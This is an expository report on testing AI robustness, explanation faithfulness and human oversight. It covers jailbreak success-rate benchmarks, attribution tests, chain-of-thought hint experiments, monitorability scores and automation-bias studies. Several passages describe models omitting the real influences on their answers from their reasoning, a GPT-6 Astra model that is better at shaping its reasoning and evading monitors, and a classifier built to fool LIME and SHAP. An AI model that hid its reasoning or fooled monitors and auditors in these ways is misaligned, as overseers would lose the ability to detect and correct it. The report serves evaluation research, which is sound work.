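If each attempt at an attack has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. But an average of 2% could also mean that the attack always works on 2% of the requests and never on the rest, so repeating it would not raise the success rate. Reporting only the single-attempt rate does not show which is the case.

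The judge that labels responses as safe or unsafe is usually another language model, because people can't read every response. If 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, a judge that flags 90% of the unsafe responses and 5% of the safe ones will report about 93 unsafe responses, nearly twice the true number. Testers can correct for this by measuring the judge's two error rates against human ratings, provided the rates are the same on attacked prompts as on ordinary ones.

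An attacker's effort is harder to standardise. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. It reports that the success rates differed by 55 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A model's result on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand a persistent attacker.

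For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure directly how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This result is useful outside the benchmark because security planners can compare the cost with a likely attacker's means. But the cost can fall as soon as someone finds a cheaper method.

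Developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These rates are comparable only if the tests used similar requests, judges, numbers of attempts and levels of effort.

### The MLCommons results

MLCommons, a consortium whose contributors include technology companies and universities, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark. The tested system answers a fixed set of risky prompts, and an ensemble of AI models evaluates the responses. The jailbreak version repeats the test after altering the prompts with known attack techniques.

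MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the first results, in which 35 of 39 anonymised systems received a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine dropped by one grade and six by two. None did better than "Good", the middle of five grades. Grades are relative to a reference system, so they don't establish how much unsafe output is acceptable.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete test of eight systems with public weights. The researchers used 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime and privacy violations, and applied 12 attacks. They left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

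Across eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Maple and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the resilience gap, which here was 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. If the overall figures weight all eight systems equally, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero.

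Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The result may also reflect errors by the judges, since the judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe. A model that refused every prompt would have a resilience gap of zero but be useless, so Maple and colleagues recommend considering safety and resilience scores together with capability scores.

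MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them and for criminals to copy them, but it also means that only approved auditors and researchers can check the details. The test covers only single prompts and leaves out agents, which are systems that use tools to act on a person's behalf.

It can be easier to tell whether an attack succeeded with an AI agent than with a chatbot. If an attacker tries to make an agent that pays invoices send money to the wrong account, a tester can check the account and doesn't need a judge to interpret a text. The success rate would still depend on the number of attempts and the attacker's effort, and a single success might matter much more than one unsafe answer in a chat.

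### What a standard could take over

A standard could already adopt named corruptions with fixed severities. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, give the example of a classifier that must keep a stated accuracy when its images contain noise of a stated severity. For attacks, the standard could also require the provider to report the permitted changes, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates.

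Standards could just as easily require confidence intervals. A score of 60% on 1,000 independently chosen images has a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%. The interval is much wider with 24 prompts per hazard. If a system gives unsafe answers to 2 of the 24, the measured rate is 8%, but the interval runs from about 1% to 27%. Requiring providers to report intervals would stop them from presenting small differences as progress.

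A sector standard could add a pass mark for accidental disturbances, because disturbances such as fog don't change in response to the test. However, developers will train their systems on any corruption that the standard names. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and cite research in which training on one kind of blur did not enable systems to cope with others. A regulator is unlikely to want to forbid a carmaker to train on fog, but it could keep some corruptions back for the test, much as the authority chooses the situations when it tests a lane-keeping system.

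A lasting pass mark for deliberate attacks is much harder to set, because attackers adapt. If the standard specifies a fixed set of attacks, the pass mark stays the same, but passing becomes weaker evidence of robustness as attackers find better methods. Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository of benchmarks and practices that providers and others can keep up to date. With updated tests, however, a product that passed in March could fail in October without having changed. The provider would need to know which result counts, since Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches of a provider's obligations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

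## Computed tests of explanations

To measure an explanation's faithfulness, testers usually change the input, or the model itself, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They have to get the evidence from the model because nobody has labelled the reasons behind a neural network's outputs, the way people label photographs to test an image classifier. These tests need no volunteers, but they can't show whether an explanation helps anyone.

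### How attribution methods work

Most computed tests apply to feature attribution. A feature is one piece of the input, such as an applicant's income or a single pixel. An attribution method gives each feature a number for its influence on a particular output.

Suppose a lender's model starts from a 10% risk of default. It adds 60 percentage points if the applicant has missed payments, a court judgment for debt, or both, and 20 points if the loan is large. An applicant with all three gets 90%.

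SHAP, a widely used method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Missed payments raise the risk by 60 points if they are added before the court judgment and by nothing if they are added after it, so they get the average, 30 points. The judgment also gets 30 and the large loan gets 20. The three add up to the 80-point rise in risk from 10% to 90%.

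LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the explanation. For images, developers often use gradient maps, which are heat maps showing how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel.

Numbers like these could help a lender who must give reasons for refusing credit but whose model does not assign separate points to each factor. They are easy to misread, however. An applicant who cleared the court judgment might expect the risk to fall by 30 percentage points, but it would stay at 90% because of the missed payments.

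### The deletion test

In a deletion test, the tester removes features in the order the explanation ranks them and records how fast the model's score falls. Suppose a model gives a scan a 90% probability of showing a tumour, and two explanations rank four regions of the scan in opposite orders. For each explanation, the tester covers the regions with grey one at a time, in its ranked order.

| Ranking | One region covered | Two | Three | All four | Average |
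|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 40% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 21% |
| D, C, B, A | 85% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 55% |

The ranking that starts with A does better, because the score collapses as soon as the tester covers that region.

The main objection is that the program has never seen a scan with grey blocks on it, so its score may fall because the image looks strange, not because the tester removed evidence of a tumour. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of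 the useful information, and the original network had failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each removal of pixels. The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Three common methods, including plain gradient maps, did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better.

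Both tests were also tried on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in that order lowered accuracy quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

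Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on three image collections, which required 540 modified data sets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, a 2019 paper that compared eight methods, left ImageNet out of this test because it would have required too many retraining sessions.

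Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanations. A hospital, for example, may want to know why its program flagged a particular scan. Retraining shows whether the highlighted pixels contain information about tumours, but a new network could learn to use that information even if the hospital's program ignored it.

### Explanations that don't depend on the model

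Another test, which takes less computation, damages the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the heat maps. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that described its reasoning should have changed.

Plain gradient maps changed when the network was randomised, as did those from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it is computed, produced almost the same map however much of the network was randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without a trained model. People may find such a map convincing because it highlights the outline of a bird, for example, where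 they would look too.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. For some other methods, the maps looked similar even though the underlying values had changed sign, so visual inspection is a poor way to check an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method that fails on one task may therefore still be suitable for others. Passing is also weak evidence that a method explains the model correctly, since a map can depend on the model and still misrepresent it.

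### Disagreement and manipulation

A developer who runs two attribution methods on the same output may get different reasons for it. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, 84% of the data scientists had run into such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to decide which explanation to trust.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried to train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. Agreement makes a developer's work easier, but two methods can miss the same thing, and a provider could use this training to make an explanation look better supported than it is.

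Providers can also rig explanations. LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) with a classifier that recognises such inputs. It applies a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the explanation describes the harmless rule. The attack deliberately uses the same weakness that undermines the deletion test. Researchers were still looking for defences against it in 2025 (*SHLIME*, 2025). An auditor who suspects a provider of rigging therefore needs access to the model and real cases, not just the provider's explanations.

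### Whether the metrics agree

Open-source toolkits such as Quantus and OpenXAI let developers run several metrics on the same explanation. One metric in Quantus, used in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), changes the features and compares the effect on the prediction with the explanation's attributions, giving a score from −1 to 1. These toolkits make tests easy to repeat, but developers still have to choose the metric.

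That choice can reverse the result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three established metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the score drops when the tester keeps only the features named in the explanation, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the tester removes those features, so a large drop is good.

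The conflict appears in the earlier example of the lender's model, where one explanation of the 90% score includes only the missed payments and the other only the large loan.

| Explanation | Score with only this factor | Drop (small is better) | Score without this factor | Drop (large is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70% | 20 points | 90% | 0 points |
| Large loan | 30% | 60 points | 70% | 20 points |

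"Missed payments" does better on sufficiency and "large loan" does better on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. Missed payments alone are enough to produce a high score, but removing them does not change the score while the court judgment remains.

Infidelity, the remaining metric, tests the attribution numbers:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − observed change)²

SHAP assigned 30 points to the court judgment. Removing the judgment alone changes the score by 0, so the squared error is 900. Removing the judgment and the missed payments together changes the score by 60, as predicted, so the squared error is 0. The test result therefore depends on which combinations the tester removes and how often.

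Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete idea that has to be filled in for each setting. They apply this to a US bank's proposal for choosing the reasons given in credit refusal notices. The proposal ranks possible lists of reasons by their average contribution under a version of SHAP. The law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the choices in this procedure but leave others open. If a standard required "faithful" explanations without specifying a metric, a provider could pick the one on which its product did best.

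The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that popular metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method with the highest score on one metric often has the lowest on another. It recommends that developers use several metrics and report where they conflict. This is sensible advice for research, but a certification body with conflicting scores still has to decide whether the product passes.

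Some tests are also easy to satisfy. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) counts how often a change to the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than an equal change to the bottom-ranked one. A random ranking of the features would succeed about half the time, so a score of 60% would be poor.

SHAP has also performed poorly in recent work on language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's predictions with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a model. In the linear version of the test, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and no better than chance for its direction (−0.05). The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

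### Planting a hint

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model may reach its answer for reasons that don't appear in this text, even though the text reads like a plain-language explanation.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and extends the experiment to 12 models with public weights.

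Young used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Young told the model, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The five kinds of hint that Young could analyse as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

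Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4% of the time, but the claim about an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. The number of parameters a model used explained little of the variation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a judge with broader criteria and possible updates to the model. A model's score in a hint experiment therefore depends partly on how the experiment is designed.

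Changing only the judge changes the score considerably. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same cases in three ways and got faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 98.9% when Young combined keyword rules with a panel of three judges, but seventh with 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged alone.

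Another weakness of the design is that Young ran each question only once without a hint. A model whose answer varies between runs might have switched even without the hint, in which case the hint had no influence for its reasoning to mention.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models. But an overseer benefits only if the product displays the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the cues in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

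### Scoring how well reasoning can be monitored

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. The reasoning can be incomplete, as long as it contains enough evidence for a monitor, usually another language model, to notice the problem. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of tests for this quality, monitorability, which they define as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of what the model did.

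The tests fall into three groups. Intervention tests add a hint or make another change and check whether it influenced the answer. Process tests check which steps the model took, such as which theorem it used in a proof. Outcome tests check a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI combines two rates into one score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives as

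g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases with the property and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor can't score well by sacrificing one for the other. One that flags every case scores zero because it clears none. The two rates resemble an overseer's catch rate and false override rate.

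Intervention tests must correct for the runs in which a model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks option B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 runs with a hint pointing to B. About 40 of the 60 must then be due to the hint, or (60 − 20)/60 = 67%. If the reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 24 of the 60, or 40%, the score for detecting influence is 40/67, or 0.6. Scores are capped at 1.

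Repeated runs account for a model whose answers vary, but they don't identify which 40 answers the hint caused. A monitor could therefore get a perfect score by flagging all 20 answers that would have occurred anyway and only 20 of the 40 that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that it is usually impossible to identify which individual outcomes an intervention caused. The 67% is also a minimum, since the hint may have contributed to more of the answers.

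*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) used the same calculation to test a popular defence of written reasoning. According to this defence, a model may invent a justification for an easy answer it has already reached, but when a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the text has to contain the real reasoning.

To check this, Bürger and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families and kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without written reasoning. On a difficult thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

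These diagnoses were correct, so the omission does not show bad medicine. But a doctor who checked the reasoning for bias would have missed the role of the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer without being written down. They expect monitoring to work better when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. Monitoring would then be more useful for catching an elaborate sabotage plan than for finding a subtle bias.

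### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability was lower than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurements are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI ran its tests with a monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the reasoning or saw everything, and higher when the monitor saw only the actions and outputs.

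Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes shorter reasoning, which is more often empty or nearly empty and often lacks the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length, much of the gap disappeared. The gap remained in a test on health questions involving a patient's opinion, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared unrelated to the change.

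The scores contain errors. In a test of whether the model asks for confirmation before acting, OpenAI reviewed the misses by hand and found that most came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader that supplied the reference answer. In a coding test, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's harmless but suspicious-looking reasoning, which lowered Sol's score. Small differences between models on a single test therefore mean little, although the overall decline covers many tests.

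OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on request, for instance by using only lowercase letters. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with more control over its reasoning could in principle keep evidence out of it. When instructed to escape detection, Astra was generally better at it than Sol. Controllability is still an imperfect proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found across 12 models that the relationship between the two varies with the instruction and the test.

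Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors of written reasoning to read. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve with no written reasoning, on a scale based on time. Astra scored 30.9 minutes and Sol scored 3.6.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. This is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI acknowledges that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

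### The missing reference answer and pass mark

Researchers can know the right explanation when they have planted the cause. Hooker and colleagues did this with artificial data, and the hint experiments used a professor's supposed opinion as the planted cause. In ordinary use there is no planted cause, so when a tumour-detection program flags a scan, its developer has no agreed list of the factors that mattered. Bürger and colleagues argue that such a list is not well defined for written reasoning, because a complete account would reproduce the whole calculation and someone has to decide which factors are important enough to mention.

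The test methods are closer to being standardised. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), another developer used OpenAI's published tests to compare its model with one of similar size. It selected questions using one set of responses and scored them using another, so that hints that seemed effective by luck would not distort the result. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a separate benchmark, MonitorBench, that calculates detection of influence the same way.

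Studies still differ on the minimum effect an intervention must have. OpenAI leaves out an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the instances show a detectable effect, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* requires the intervention to change at least 5% of outputs, and Bürger and colleagues require a rise of more than 8 percentage points in the target answer. A standard could settle these differences fairly easily.

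Setting a pass mark would be much harder. OpenAI has committed not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it doesn't state the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. He and others worried that Astra's design, which reportedly passes information through the same layers repeatedly, would encourage competitors to build models with less readable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that its architecture did not cause the rise in controllability.

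Attribution methods have no accepted minimum score either, and nobody has shown that raising a deletion or sufficiency score by a given amount prevents a given number of wrong refusals or missed tumours.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Using a model whose calculation people can follow is one way to avoid the problem of the missing reference answer. In a credit points system, the points are both the explanation and the calculation. An examiner can add them up to confirm that they produce the score, so no separate method is needed to estimate what mattered. This would also rule out the trick that Slack and colleagues used, provided the lender runs the published model.

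The case is strongest for decisions based on a modest number of meaningful facts, such as income and payment history. It is weaker for images, where no single pixel means much. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in explanations, shown as maps of the picture's patches. Randomising the network's weights changed the maps substantially, as it should. But these maps show only where the evidence was. A doctor can see that a region raised the tumour score, but not whether the program responded to the tissue or to a mark left by the scanner.

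The same idea can work for language models on some tasks. Young describes Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Anyone can check how the program produced the result, but the translation remains unexplained, and many questions cannot be written as a program.

A points system with 500 factors is faithful but too long for an applicant to use, and a lender who shortens it to four reasons has to choose which factors to leave out. A simpler model may also make more errors. To decide whether the simplicity is worth any extra errors, the lender would have to train both a simple and a complex model and compare their errors on the same applicants.

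## Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

A lender's points system or a model's written reasoning protects an applicant from a wrong output only if someone notices the error and acts on it. Researchers can measure how often people do this by giving them outputs with known errors.

### Catch rates and false overrides

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer rejects 30 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The catch rate is 60%, the false override rate is 10%, and 24% of the overseer's 125 rejections are justified.

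Suppose the developer improves the system until only 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong. At the same two rates, the overseer catches 3 errors and rejects about 100 correct outputs, so only about 3% of the rejections are justified. The overseer is as good as before, but a manager who looks only at the rejections might tell them to stop rejecting outputs.

An overseer can catch a larger share of errors by rejecting more outputs, whether they are right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by 20 researchers from fields including psychology, computer science and law, treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task.

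In the standard version of the theory, every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. The suspicion that correct outputs arouse follows a bell curve, and wrong outputs follow the same curve shifted upwards. Sensitivity, written d′, is the size of that shift in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the overseer starts rejecting. Using the inverse normal function from randomised smoothing,

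d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false override rate)

The overseer in the example has a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct output. With the same sensitivity and a higher threshold, the overseer might override only 2% of correct outputs but would catch only 30% of the wrong ones. With a lower threshold, the overseer could catch 84% of the wrong outputs but would override 30% of the correct ones. As with the two error rates in biometrics, a standard would therefore have to limit both missed errors and overrides of correct outputs, or set a minimum sensitivity.

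Intervention time runs from when a wrong output appears to when the overseer's action takes effect. As with takeover times in cars, an average doesn't show how slow the slowest people are, so a tester should report the share of interventions that take effect before the deadline. An overseer who recognises 60% of wrong outputs but stops only 75% of those in time has an effective catch rate of 45%.

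The tester also has to define what counts as catching an error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Ratings were grouped as benign, intermediate or malignant. If the AI calls a malignant tumour benign and the trainee calls it intermediate, the trainee has rejected the suggestion but is still wrong. Two laboratories would report different catch rates for the same people if only one of them counted such answers as catches.

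### Why testers plant errors

A tester needs about 370 wrong outputs to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If 5 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, collecting 370 takes about 74,000 cases. An overseer who handles 100 cases a day would need 740 working days, or about three years. Someone else would also have to check all 74,000 cases to find the errors the overseer missed.

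Planted errors solve both problems, because the tester controls how many there are and knows where they are. With one planted error in every 50 cases, the same overseer would see 370 in 185 working days.

Airport security has used this method for years through threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag while a screener is working. The screener flags the bag or lets it through. The software then shows that the threat was artificial and records the result, and the screener can look at the real bag again. Airports can use these records to measure each screener's detection rate and decide who needs training.

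A hospital would have to be more careful, because testers who plant a wrong suggestion in a real patient's file have to be certain they can remove it before anyone acts on it. Using fictional patients would be safer, although staff may recognise that they aren't real.

The proportion of cases with errors matters too, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. A test with many planted errors can therefore make overseers look better than they are in ordinary work. Studies of radiologists often use proportions far above one in 50. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in routine screening. The European draft on human oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, but results from those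 tests would be comparable only if someone set the proportion for all of them.

Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes an AI system makes by itself. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a programming course at the University of Auckland. Students asked a language model for code, which the course software ran against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student got it unchanged. If it passed, the software had the model write five subtly broken versions and gave the student the first one that ran but failed the tests.

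The comparison covered 917 students and 2,636 work sessions. Students edited the code directly more often after planted bugs than after the model's own failures, and their next attempt succeeded more often. After the model's own failures, they more often rewrote their instructions to it. The students could see that a test had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people notice errors unaided. But it suggests that a test based on small planted faults could overstate how well people handle an AI system that has misunderstood the task.

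### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

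When the suggestion was correct, a radiologist who gave the wrong rating must have overridden it, so the share of wrong ratings is the false override rate. When the suggestion was wrong, the catch rate is at least the share of correct ratings, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion but picked another wrong category.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion (minimum catch rate) | Wrong ratings after a correct suggestion (false override rate) |
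|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |

These figures imply a sensitivity of at least about 0.8 for the very experienced group and at least about zero for the inexperienced group. A sensitivity of zero would mean that the radiologists departed from correct suggestions as readily as from wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

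A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in its field, but warns against applying the percentages to practice. The AI was simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is an artificial rate. The figures also compare images that had correct suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images without a suggestion.

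*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false alarm on the screen they did so in only 7 of 30. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

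Experience protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammography experiment. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few readers. The aneurysm result also concerns false alarms, so it provides little evidence about whether an expert would notice an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

### Physicians with a language model

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered a trial, *Trust or Verify?*, to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations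 for three of the six cases.

Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on a scale that covered the diagnosis, the reasoning and the proposed next steps, while those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

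Automation bias may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison group had good advice in all six cases. A physician who spotted and ignored a planted error would still have had to solve the case without the help the other group received. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

A trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment simply copied it. A classifier trained to distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians caught the chatbot's errors. If the chatbot's assessments were mostly correct, physicians who accepted every one might have written much the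 same notes as physicians who worked alone.

### Programmers and code reviewers

Software is convenient for these experiments because testers can often prove which outputs are wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers each judge ten assertions, which are short statements that check whether a function's result is correct. Language models wrote the assertions, and half of each programmer's ten were wrong.

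One wrong assertion was for a function that looks for two numbers in a list that are close together. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair with equal values, so it would raise an error if the list contained the same number twice and the function correctly reported a close pair.

The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions (their catch rate) and 74% of the correct ones, so their false override rate was 26% and their sensitivity about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement, at around 4 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified the errors they missed. When ten programmers talked through their reasoning, they often compared the assertion with the function's description piece by piece, which can miss a logical error if the pieces all seem to match.

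Kaufman and colleagues chose ten assertions per person because participants in a pilot began to lose attention after ten. The session took 45 to 60 minutes. An overseer may have to work a whole shift, and none of these experiments measured how the catch rate changes over that length of time.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), the AI's errors were faults it missed. The researchers planted 48 faults across 12 small programs, and 29 developers reviewed the programs with or without a list of problems from ChatGPT. On average, the list included 42% of the planted faults. Reviewers found a median of 50%, whether or not they had the list.

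Developers who were given ChatGPT's list of review points kept 89% of them and mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. They found hardly any additional planted faults. Developers without the list looked more widely and commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who had it. The list increased the number of minor problems reported but not the number of serious ones, and it saved no time.

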